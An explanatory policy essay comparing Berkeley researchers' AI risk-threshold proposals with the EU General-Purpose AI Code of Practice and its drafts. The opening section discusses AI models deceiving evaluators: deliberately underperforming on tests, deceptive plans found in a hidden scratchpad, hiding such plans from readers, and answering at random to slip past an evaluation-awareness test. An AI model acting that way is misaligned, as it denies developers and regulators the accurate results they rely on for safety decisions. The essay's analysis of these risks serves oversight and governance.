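All of these thresholds depend on accurate test results. A model that recognised a test could deliberately perform badly, and its developer might then release it, believing it was harmless. Raman and colleagues therefore treat deceiving evaluators as an intolerable risk in itself. They set the threshold at the point where a model can "substantially and persistently" deceive evaluators about its capabilities or safety, and they have high confidence in this threshold.

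Applying it is harder, because they didn't consider methods for detecting deception mature enough for high-stakes decisions. In one experiment they cite, testers gave a model a hidden scratchpad for its reasoning and found deceptive plans there. A more capable model might keep such plans out of the scratchpad if it realised that people could read it. Methods that look for signs of dishonesty inside the model seemed promising but needed more work.

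The Berkeley researchers instead propose testing for a precursor, the ability to tell an evaluation from real use. A model that guesses will be right about half the time. If a model is right at least 60% of the time, developers should treat it as an intolerable risk unless they have strong evidence that its goals match their own. They should test often during training and stop scaling up the model if it reaches the threshold.

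The researchers are less confident in this number and offer it as an illustration. A model that guesses on a 100-question test will score 60 or more about 3% of the time, so frequent testing would produce false alarms unless the tests were longer. A more serious problem is that a deceptive model could also answer at random. It would then score about 50% however well it understood its situation, so the test would miss the kind of model it is meant to catch.

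Breaching a risk threshold doesn't always have to stop development. For misinformation, the researchers recommend keeping a model out of sensitive uses when its risk of error is high and poorly understood, but allowing it elsewhere. An error rate that does little damage in answers about house plants could be dangerous in medical advice.

### The case for saying no

On 16 June 2025, less than four weeks before the final Code came out, the five researchers argued in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) that these questions had become urgent. They pointed to two recent models. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 in May with stronger protections against jailbreaks and theft, after finding "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process of acquiring biological weapons. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for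 cyberattacks and that a later version might reach the critical level within months.

Both companies had set their own thresholds, run the tests and decided how to respond. Newman and colleagues contrasted this with food safety and pharmaceuticals, where manufacturers don't have the final say on whether a product is safe. They wanted governments, academics and civil society to help set AI thresholds and monitor how close models came to reaching them. They thought cross-industry groups weren't necessarily independent, because leading developers provide nearly all their funding. They also wrote that refusing to release a model had to be an option if it approached an intolerable threshold.

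The two examples are evidence that models were approaching the companies' thresholds, which differ from Berkeley's. Google's alert was meant to go off before the model reached a dangerous level, and Anthropic responded with extra mitigation, which the Seoul commitments allow. The stronger part of the argument is that outsiders had no say in whether those responses were adequate.

The following year, Anthropic announced that it would not broadly release its model Claude Mythos Preview. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026) presents this as a sign that some AI companies have begun to restrain themselves. The researchers had demanded both a willingness to say no and independent oversight. Anthropic's decision met only the first demand, because the company made the decision itself.

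## How far does the final Code match what the Berkeley researchers proposed?

The final Code matches the Berkeley researchers' proposals mostly on procedure. Signatories must set thresholds in advance, leave a safety margin, hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable and, in most cases, bring in outside evaluators. But the Code lets companies choose their own thresholds, which the researchers opposed, and it doesn't require every signatory to assess the risk of discrimination. There is little evidence that the similarities came from Berkeley's work, since most of the shared ideas had already appeared elsewhere.

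### How a company decides that a risk is acceptable

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the duties for models with systemic risk. Each signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework that explains how it will assess and reduce those risks, and must finalise it at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Before release, the company then works through four steps:

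1. It identifies the model's systemic risks and develops scenarios for how each could cause harm.
2. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It compares the results with the criteria in its Framework.
4. If the risk isn't acceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

The criteria are usually "systemic risk tiers", which work much like the thresholds in the Berkeley paper. A company must define the tiers by what the model can do, and may also consider the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must also explain why staying within its criteria makes each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

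The comparison must include a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the testers missed some of its abilities, or users find ways around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must take whatever steps are necessary, from restricting the model to recalling it. The same test applies to further development and to the company's own use of the model.

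The Code contains no numerical limits. Suppose two companies each find that their model raises novices' chance of success at a stage of making a biological weapon by 30 percentage points. One has adopted the Berkeley threshold of 25 points and doesn't release its model. The other has set its threshold at 45 points, allows 10 points for error and releases its model. Both could be following the Code if they can justify their choices to the AI Office.

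### Six positions compared

| Berkeley position | Drafts of the Code | Final Code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set risk thresholds in advance (2023 Profile; specific thresholds in February 2025) | First: a tier at which risk is "intolerable" without safeguards. Second: an "unacceptable" tier for every identified risk | Measurable tiers for four mandatory risks; tiers or other criteria for the rest | Match on method, but no numerical limits |
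| Leave a safety margin (February 2025) | First: none. Second: "considerable". Third: "sufficiently wide", and in numbers where possible | "Appropriate" to the risk | Match |
| Governments set the acceptable level of harm (February 2025) | First: companies say when outsiders must authorise a decision. Second: companies follow any AI Office guidance on unacceptable risk | Companies set the level and disclose whether outsiders influence their decisions | Absent |
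| Don't judge a model only against the latest models (February 2025) | Second: similarity to models already on the EU market can remove the need for outside assessment. Third: allowances only for models derived from an assessed one | Fewer duties for a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model" | Partial match |
| Set thresholds for discrimination and other societal harms (February 2025) | First and second: discrimination is a mandatory risk | Companies must consider these harms but may conclude that they aren't systemic risks | Partial match |
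| Use independent outside checks (January and June 2025) | First: before deployment. Second: only in specified cases | Required, with two exceptions | Match on testing, not on setting thresholds |

### Who has the final say

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came closest to Berkeley's view that companies shouldn't set the limits alone. Under this draft, companies would define their risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale" where possible, and follow any AI Office guidance on how much risk was unacceptable. The chairs dropped the common scale from the next draft, explaining that it contradicted companies' freedom to define tiers in different ways. Without a common scale, regulators will find it harder to tell whether one company tolerates more risk than another.

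Under the final Code, companies must disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence their decisions to proceed, but they don't have to give outsiders any say. The AI Office receives each unredacted Framework and, normally by the time the model goes on the market, a Model Report in which the company justifies the release. This partly meets Berkeley's demand that developers show their models are safe, but the company doesn't need the regulator's agreement before release.

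The chairs did move towards the Berkeley view, set out by Raman and colleagues, that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), a company that had stopped work on a model could resume after presenting a cost-benefit analysis. Neither the second draft nor the final Code includes this option. A company could still consider benefits, though, when deciding what counts as an "acceptable" risk.

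### Comparisons with other models

The Berkeley researchers feared that if companies judged each model against the latest ones, a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large one. The chairs had a similar concern, and warned in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that too broad a definition of similar models could "open a big loop-hole". They therefore let companies reuse an earlier risk analysis only for models derived directly from a model that had passed it, such as a fine-tuned or compressed version.

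The final rule is broader. A model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, and it has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The reference model can be one that has been through the Code's full process or one that was on the market before the Code came out. In both cases, the company must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

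Similarity mainly exempts the company from outside evaluation and some reporting, and doesn't make a risk acceptable in itself. But Samwald and colleagues also let companies disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. If each new model served as the reference for the next, those increases could accumulate in the way the Berkeley researchers feared. A company could prevent this by always comparing its models with the original, but the Code doesn't require that.

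The Code's security rules also compare models. A company doesn't have to protect a model against theft if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. This is reasonable, because a thief would gain little from stealing it. But as open-weight models improve, the exemption will cover more models, regardless of how dangerous they are.

### Which risks every company must assess

Every signatory must assess four "specified systemic risks":

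- **CBRN:** enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for attackers to obtain weapons
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- **Harmful manipulation:** strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers

These correspond to four of the eight Berkeley categories. The Code treats a fifth, deception, as a possible source of loss of control or manipulation. The remaining three (toxicity, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption) are not mandatory.

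The list was longer in the first draft, which had six risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. In the second draft, the chairs merged automated research into loss of human oversight, which left five. They kept discrimination, explaining that a biased model could pass illegal patterns on to many products built on it.

Discrimination had apparently been dropped from the list of mandatory risks by March 2025. METR, an AI evaluation group, wrote an example *Safety and Security Framework* based mainly on the third draft, and it lists only the four risks in the final Code. In the third draft, the chairs also made tiers optional for risks outside the mandatory list, after some participants argued that tiers might not suit those risks.

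Companies must still look for other risks, starting with five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples they must draw on include discrimination, loss of privacy, threats to economic security, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Each company then decides which of these are systemic risks that its model poses. For those, it can use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

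This leaves companies considerable room to exclude discrimination. Suppose banks use a model to score loan applications and it underrates applicants from a minority. The developer has to consider discrimination, but under the Act a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The developer could argue that much simpler models show the same bias, so the bias isn't a systemic risk. If the AI Office accepted that argument, the developer wouldn't need to set any threshold for discrimination under the Code. Raman and colleagues wanted a threshold for every model that could cause such harm on a large scale.

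### Objections from providers

The sharpest documented dispute was over outside evaluation. The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before deployment. According to the chairs' notes in the second draft, providers objected that there were still few qualified evaluators, that the tests could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule might in practice amount to prior approval. Other participants wanted mandatory testing.

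The chairs responded by limiting the duty to two cases. A company needed outside assessors if it couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess a risk itself. It could disagree with the assessors as long as it recorded the disagreement.

The final Code is stricter. Qualified outside evaluators must test every model for each systemic risk, unless the model is similarly safe or safer, or the company searched early for evaluators and found none. The search can be a public call open for 20 business days. A company that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. These rules address the complaint about the shortage of evaluators without letting companies skip the search. The fear of prior approval also seems overstated, because the Code doesn't let evaluators or the AI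 Office block a release in advance.

Under the Code, the evaluators must be financially independent of the company and have adequate access, including to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, as the Berkeley researchers recommended. But the researchers wanted outsiders to help set the thresholds as well as run the tests.

Providers and other participants won concessions elsewhere. The first draft would have required companies to send the AI Office the same safety reports that they used for their own decisions. Some respondents called this onerous and warned that it would harm internal decision-making. For example, legal departments might require strict approval before staff could study systemic risks. The chairs dropped the requirement and instead asked companies for the reasoning behind their decisions. They also gave up on numerical performance targets, such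 as the share of staff hours to spend on exploratory safety research, because companies could meet many of them without becoming safer.

### Objections to the risk list

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, had opposed the list of mandatory risks since the first draft, and it repeated the objection in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft. It wanted companies to focus on more immediate concerns, with regular updates to the Code as the technology changed, instead of trying to predict risks years ahead. It also welcomed guidance that took account of what smaller companies can do.

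A fixed list can put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Tests for biological weapons or sophisticated cyberattacks need specialists whom a large laboratory may already employ but a start-up would have to hire. But the list applies only to models with systemic risk, and the chairs assumed that few companies would provide them. Samwald and colleagues also let small and medium-sized companies write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluations, though these concessions help more with paperwork than with the cost of the tests. Still, company size is a poor reason to skip a test, because a biological weapon would be just as deadly if a small company's model had helped someone build it.

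The Berkeley researchers were further from Hugging Face's position on this question than the Code is. They wanted more categories of risk, and the Profile applies the same guidance to open and closed models. They shared Hugging Face's interest in present-day harms such as discrimination, but would have added these to the catastrophic risks.

Civil-society groups pressed for more protection for people affected by AI. After the third draft, Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said the Code had to reflect the interests of people who use AI products or are subject to them. She compared general-purpose models to car engines, saying that regulators set safety standards for the engine instead of certifying every vehicle model built with it. The comparison supports keeping discrimination on the list, because bias in one model can reach thousands of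 products.

One argument for taking discrimination off the list is that bias depends heavily on the product. A developer can't easily predict how a bank will turn a model's output into a lending decision, and the Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring. However, those rules won't apply until December 2027, and the bank may be unable to correct a flaw in the underlying model. The difficulty of predicting bias also doesn't fully explain the removal, because the chairs kept discrimination in the second draft, when one of their stated criteria was already that a provider could meaningfully assess the risk.

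The Berkeley researchers were closer to civil society here, since they listed discrimination alongside weapons and cyberattacks. But their threshold for discrimination was vague and relied on industry standards, so it would have given the chairs little help in deciding what a developer should measure.

### Did the shared ideas come from Berkeley?

The final Safety and Security chapter doesn't cite CLTC, and neither do the three drafts' measures on identifying and analysing risk. This is only weak evidence that CLTC had no influence, because the Code cites few sources. The final chapter does mention a report by the think tank RAND on securing model weights. In the second draft, the chairs recommended separate teams for taking, managing and auditing risk. This is much like the "three lines of defence" in the Berkeley Profile, but the chairs credited the Institute of Internal Auditors.

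The idea of setting thresholds in advance also has well-documented earlier sources. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, six months before the Code's first draft, companies promised to set such thresholds. The draft describes its top tier as "intolerable absent appropriate safeguards", which closely resembles their promise. In the second draft, the chairs cited the Seoul commitments by name in the measure on outside input into companies' decisions.

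Company policies were another likely source. Anthropic, for example, was already using capability thresholds in October 2024. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) notes that interest in risk management has grown in government frameworks, including the draft Code's call for risk tiers, and in companies' self-regulation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists the Code's rule on acceptable risk alongside five companies' policies, but the versions it uses date from April to September 2025, too late to show where the rule came from.

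Markus Anderljung co-wrote a paper on thresholds before he helped draft the Code as a vice-chair of the working group on governance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares limits on a model's capabilities with limits on risk itself, such as a maximum increase in the likelihood of a costly cyberattack. Anderljung's role doesn't prove that he brought the idea of thresholds into the Code, but it is a more direct link than any known between Berkeley and the Code.

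The Berkeley paper also came too late to influence the first two drafts. Raman and colleagues published it in February 2025 and posted it to a preprint server on 4 March, a week before the third draft. The second draft, from December 2024, already had safety margins, tiers for unacceptable risk and a duty to use outside assessors in some cases. Several later revisions went against the paper. The chairs removed the common scale, made tiers optional for some risks and took discrimination off the mandatory list.

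The main later change that brought the Code closer to Berkeley's proposals was the stricter rule on outside evaluation. Other participants had asked for mandatory testing from the start, so the chairs didn't need the paper to prompt them. The 2023 Profile came early enough to influence every draft, but its advice to set risk thresholds was general and closely resembles the advice in the other sources.

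Indirect influence is still possible. A drafter might have attended one of the Berkeley workshops, for instance, but nobody has documented this. The closest known link is Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the expert survey that cited the 2023 Profile. He was a vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency and copyright, which didn't write the rules on systemic risk.
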